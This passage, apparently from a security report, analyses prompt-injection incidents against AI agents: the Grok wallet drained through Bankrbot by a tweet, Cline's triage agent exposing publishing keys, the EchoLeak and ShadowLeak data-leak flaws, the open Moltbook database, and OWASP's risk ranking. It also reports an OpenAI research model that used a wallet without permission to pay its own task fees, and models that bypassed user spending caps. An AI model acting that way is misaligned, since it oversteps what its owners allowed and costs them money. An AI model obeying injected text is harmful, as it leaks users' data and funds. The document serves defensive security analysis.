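Bankrbot, a bot that makes cryptocurrency payments in response to public posts, creates a wallet for every account on the social network X that deals with it, including the account of xAI's chatbot, Grok. According to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, an attacker wrote a post that got Grok to publish a reply containing a payment instruction. Bankrbot treated the reply as an order and sent the attacker 3 billion units of a currency called DRB from Grok's wallet.

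The payment is well documented, because Bankrbot announced it and the transfer is on a public blockchain. The cause is slightly less certain, because the attacker's post disappeared before CryptoSlate could examine it. But Bankr's developer confirmed that an earlier version of the bot ignored Grok's replies to prevent this kind of chain, and that Bankr lost this protection when it rewrote the software. Bankr has since added a stronger block.

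The developer said 80% of the funds had come back, which would leave $31,000 to $40,000 outstanding. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) classifies the case as actual harm to property, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* describes it more cautiously, with "reportedly" in almost every sentence. Both entries rely on news reports, so they add little independent confirmation.

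Of the reported cases, this one is closest to what could go wrong on Moltbook. One AI account published a post, and another bot with access to a wallet obeyed it and transferred the money. The victim was unusual, though, because Bankr had created the wallet automatically and probably nobody had thought about what limits it needed.

The stolen key belonged to Cline, which makes a programming agent. In December 2025, Cline set up a separate agent, based on Claude, to sort problem reports on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and the agent could run commands while handling it. Cline's *Post-mortem* explains that an attacker could use this to reach the keys for publishing new versions of Cline's software.

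The security researcher Adnan Khan privately warned Cline about the flaw on 1 January. Cline didn't act until Khan published the flaw on 9 February. It then removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its keys, but in one case it deleted the wrong key and left the exposed one working. On 17 February, an unknown person used the exposed key to publish a version of Cline's command-line program that also installed OpenClaw.

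The Hacker News (2026) reported in February that the unauthorised version was available for about eight hours and that developers' computers downloaded it roughly 4,000 times. A researcher at Endor Labs rated the impact as low because OpenClaw isn't malicious and the installation didn't start its main service. Cline found no other altered releases and says nobody took user data. It now publishes without a long-lived key that could be stolen.

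The key was stolen, probably through prompt injection. The Hacker News states that the attacker used the flaw Khan had found. Cline credits Khan with spotting signs of compromise in its release system, but its account only explains how someone could have stolen the key and does not show the text used to do it.

Some other stories about agents and money don't involve prompt injection. Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* that in June 2026 an OpenAI research model used a cryptocurrency wallet without permission to pay fees for its own task. The tokens were for testing and had little real value. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) mentions a trading bot that sent $250,000 instead of a small tip, apparently by mistake. Nobody has shown that agents made any of the payments to the address on the fake library site that Zscaler described.

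Headlines can also make experiments sound like real thefts. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) describes an experiment at Cornell Tech and Yale in which no customer's money was stolen. Nine out of ten leading models bypassed policies set by users in order to lift spending caps. Spending limits should therefore be set somewhere the agent can't change them, such as at the bank.

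### Weaknesses that researchers disclosed

In 2025, the security company Aim Security showed that an email from a stranger could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, leak an organisation's data without the recipient clicking on anything. Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) lists chat histories and documents among the data at risk. Microsoft fixed the flaw, known as EchoLeak or CVE-2025-32711, on its own servers in May 2025 and knew of no attack on customers.

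*CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in the catalogue of the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, rates EchoLeak's severity as critical, at 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft gives it the same score. The US National Vulnerability Database gives it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Neither score measures how often anyone exploits the flaw.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also describes ShadowLeak, a similar weakness in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature. A hostile email could make the feature search a connected Gmail account for sensitive information and send it to a stranger. Researchers reported the weakness in June 2025, and a fix followed in early August. There is no public evidence of victims, but the data would have left from the service's own servers, so a theft might not have appeared in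 the victim's browser or an employer's monitoring.

In July 2026, four research teams published attacks on agents within about ten days. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that one team, Manifold Security, found that any other extension installed in a user's browser could make Claude for Chrome read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. Manifold rated the flaw high severity, and critical for people who let Claude act without asking, because Claude would then read the data silently. This attack is harder than posting text on a website because the attacker needs an extension on the victim's computer. Another of the four attacks tampered with an agent's memory, which can make a single hijacking last.

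These disclosures show that the products had serious weaknesses, but not that attackers stole anything. The number of disclosures depends partly on how hard researchers look for weaknesses.

### The open Moltbook database

The biggest exposure of agents' credentials in these reports came through Moltbook's database, not through prompt injection. On 31 January 2026, three days after Moltbook opened, researchers at the security company Wiz browsed the site as ordinary visitors and within minutes found a way to read and change the entire database, according to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*.

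Moltbook stored its data with Supabase, a database hosting company. The site's pages contained a Supabase key that any visitor could find. Publishing such a key is normal, and it is safe as long as the database has rules about which rows each visitor may read or edit. Moltbook had no such rules, so the key gave everyone full access. This is an ordinary database fault that Wiz often sees in software written mostly by AI. Moltbook's founder had said publicly that AI wrote all of the site's code.

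The database held about 1.5 million agents' keys and about 35,000 email addresses. SiliconANGLE (2026) warns that the exposed credentials could have given access to other services connected to the agents. This warning seems too broad for the Moltbook keys themselves, which work only on Moltbook.

The warning does apply to the private messages. The database contained 4,060 unencrypted private conversations between agents, some of which included keys for other companies' services, such as OpenAI's. A stranger could have used those keys directly, and the owners would have been charged. Moltbook could protect its own accounts by issuing new keys, but the owners would have had to cancel the OpenAI keys themselves, and might not have known that their agents had shared them.

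Wiz could also edit other people's posts, and proved it by replacing one with a harmless test message. Moltbook blocked access to the agents' keys 83 minutes after the report, but existing posts could still be edited for another 75 minutes. After Moltbook blocked editing, the researcher could no longer restore the original text, and Moltbook later deleted the post.

The open database therefore matters for injection, even though injection didn't cause the exposure. Suppose the slug post in Ines's gardening community had been honest and collected hundreds of upvotes. A stranger could have added the sentence about turnips, or something much worse, without changing the author's name, the score or the friendly comments underneath. An agent that trusted only well-known authors would have been no safer. The attacker also wouldn't have needed to attract readers, since a post at the top of the feed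 already had thousands.

Counts of injection attempts could also miss such an edit, because a collector that saved each post only once, soon after it appeared, would have kept the original version.

SiliconANGLE reported no evidence that anyone exploited the exposed data before Moltbook secured it. This is only mildly reassuring, because copying a key leaves the original in place and a comment posted with a stolen key looks like any other comment from that agent. A second researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, found the same fault independently, which makes it more likely that other people did too. But the site was only a few days old, and Moltbook fixed everything within three hours of the report.

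### Keys in public posts

Agents can also expose credentials by posting them. Zhang and colleagues scanned Moltbook's first nine days of posts and comments for leaked secrets and flagged 25,376 potential problems. Only 572 of these matched the patterns that keys follow, or about one in every 840 posts and comments. One had the format of an Anthropic key. Another 6,128 referred to system prompts or to the files owners use to configure their agents.

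A match could be a working key, a made-up example in a guide, a fake meant to trick someone, or a key its owner had already cancelled. Zhang and colleagues don't report testing the matches, which would have meant trying to use other people's credentials. So the 572 matches are best read as an upper limit on the number of live keys the scan found, although it would have missed any key in a format it didn't search for.

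A single account produced over 8,000 of the 25,376 matches, or nearly a third. Zhang and colleagues suspect that some owners run automated tools to extract credentials from other agents. The concentration could also come from an account posting the same text thousands of times, since repetition was extremely common on Moltbook. They don't say how many of the 572 key matches came from that account, so the number of agents that posted something resembling a key is unknown.

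The scan can't show why an agent posted a key. The agent might have obeyed another account's request for it, which would be a successful injection. It might also have copied the key by accident from its own configuration or followed careless instructions from its owner, and neither of those would be an injection.

### Why so few incidents are on record

In August 2026, OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its list of the ten most serious risks for applications built on language models. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third time in a row. But *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that prompt injection wouldn't have made the top ten if the ranking had depended only on recorded incidents.

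Both statements can be true because incidents made up a quarter of each risk's score on the list, and a vote by practitioners made up the rest. According to ReversingLabs, the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI, and 6,639 had enough detail to sort. If injection got 10 points out of 10 from the voters and 1 for incidents, while another risk got 7 and 9, injection would rank higher, with 7.75 points to 7.5.

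The first-place ranking therefore mostly reflects expert opinion. Experts are worth asking because they may know about attacks that never became public. But many of them work for companies that sell protection against injection, and several such companies praise the list in OWASP's announcement.

The incident count also has problems. A vulnerability database lists flaws whether or not anyone has exploited them, so a case like EchoLeak can count as an incident without a known victim. The categories overlap too. The Grok case involved injection, but it also fits what OWASP calls excessive agency, meaning a system has more tools, permissions or independence than it needs. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third. If cases like Grok's were counted there, the injection count would be too low.

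The low count may mean that people overstate the threat. Large numbers of agents have been reading strangers' text for most of 2026, and the public record contains one substantial theft of money, mostly reversed, and one stolen key that did little damage. The web scans found few serious attempts, and most models ignored the ones they were shown. Criminals may also have easier methods. On 31 January, anyone could have read Moltbook agents' keys directly in the database, without having to persuade an agent to reveal them.

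The other reading is that successful attacks go unnoticed or unreported. ShadowLeak could have stolen data without leaving a trace where the victim would look. Cline discovered that its key had been stolen only after someone used it to publish software under the company's name. If the thief got the key through the flaw Khan reported, they had probably had it for at least a week by then. A thief who used the key less openly might have kept it much longer.

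Companies also don't have to tell customers about every flaw they fix on their own servers. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* describes a flaw that Microsoft had already fixed and that required no action from customers. Microsoft says it published the entry for transparency. A company with a different policy could have fixed the same flaw without leaving a public record.

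A third explanation, from OWASP, is that defences are working. Its report says "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database", and concludes that the public count understates the risk. This may well be true of large companies with a security team, but it doesn't explain the lack of reported losses among people who run OpenClaw at home without one. They may rarely be attacked successfully, or they may be the least likely to work out what happened.

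Many successful injections would also be too trivial to report. At the earlier estimate of 0.16 hijackings per agent a year, 15,000 active agents on Moltbook would be hijacked about 2,400 times a year. If nearly all of these hijackings led only to an unwanted upvote or comment, there could be almost no reported incidents.

The lack of reports is stronger evidence that large thefts of money are rare than that data theft is rare. An owner usually notices a missing $2,000, and cryptocurrency payments are public, so frequent large thefts would probably have produced more than one well-documented case by now. An owner may not notice that a password or medical letter has been copied, because the original is still there. Even an owner who later discovers the leak would need the agent's logs to connect it to a post the agent read weeks earlier.
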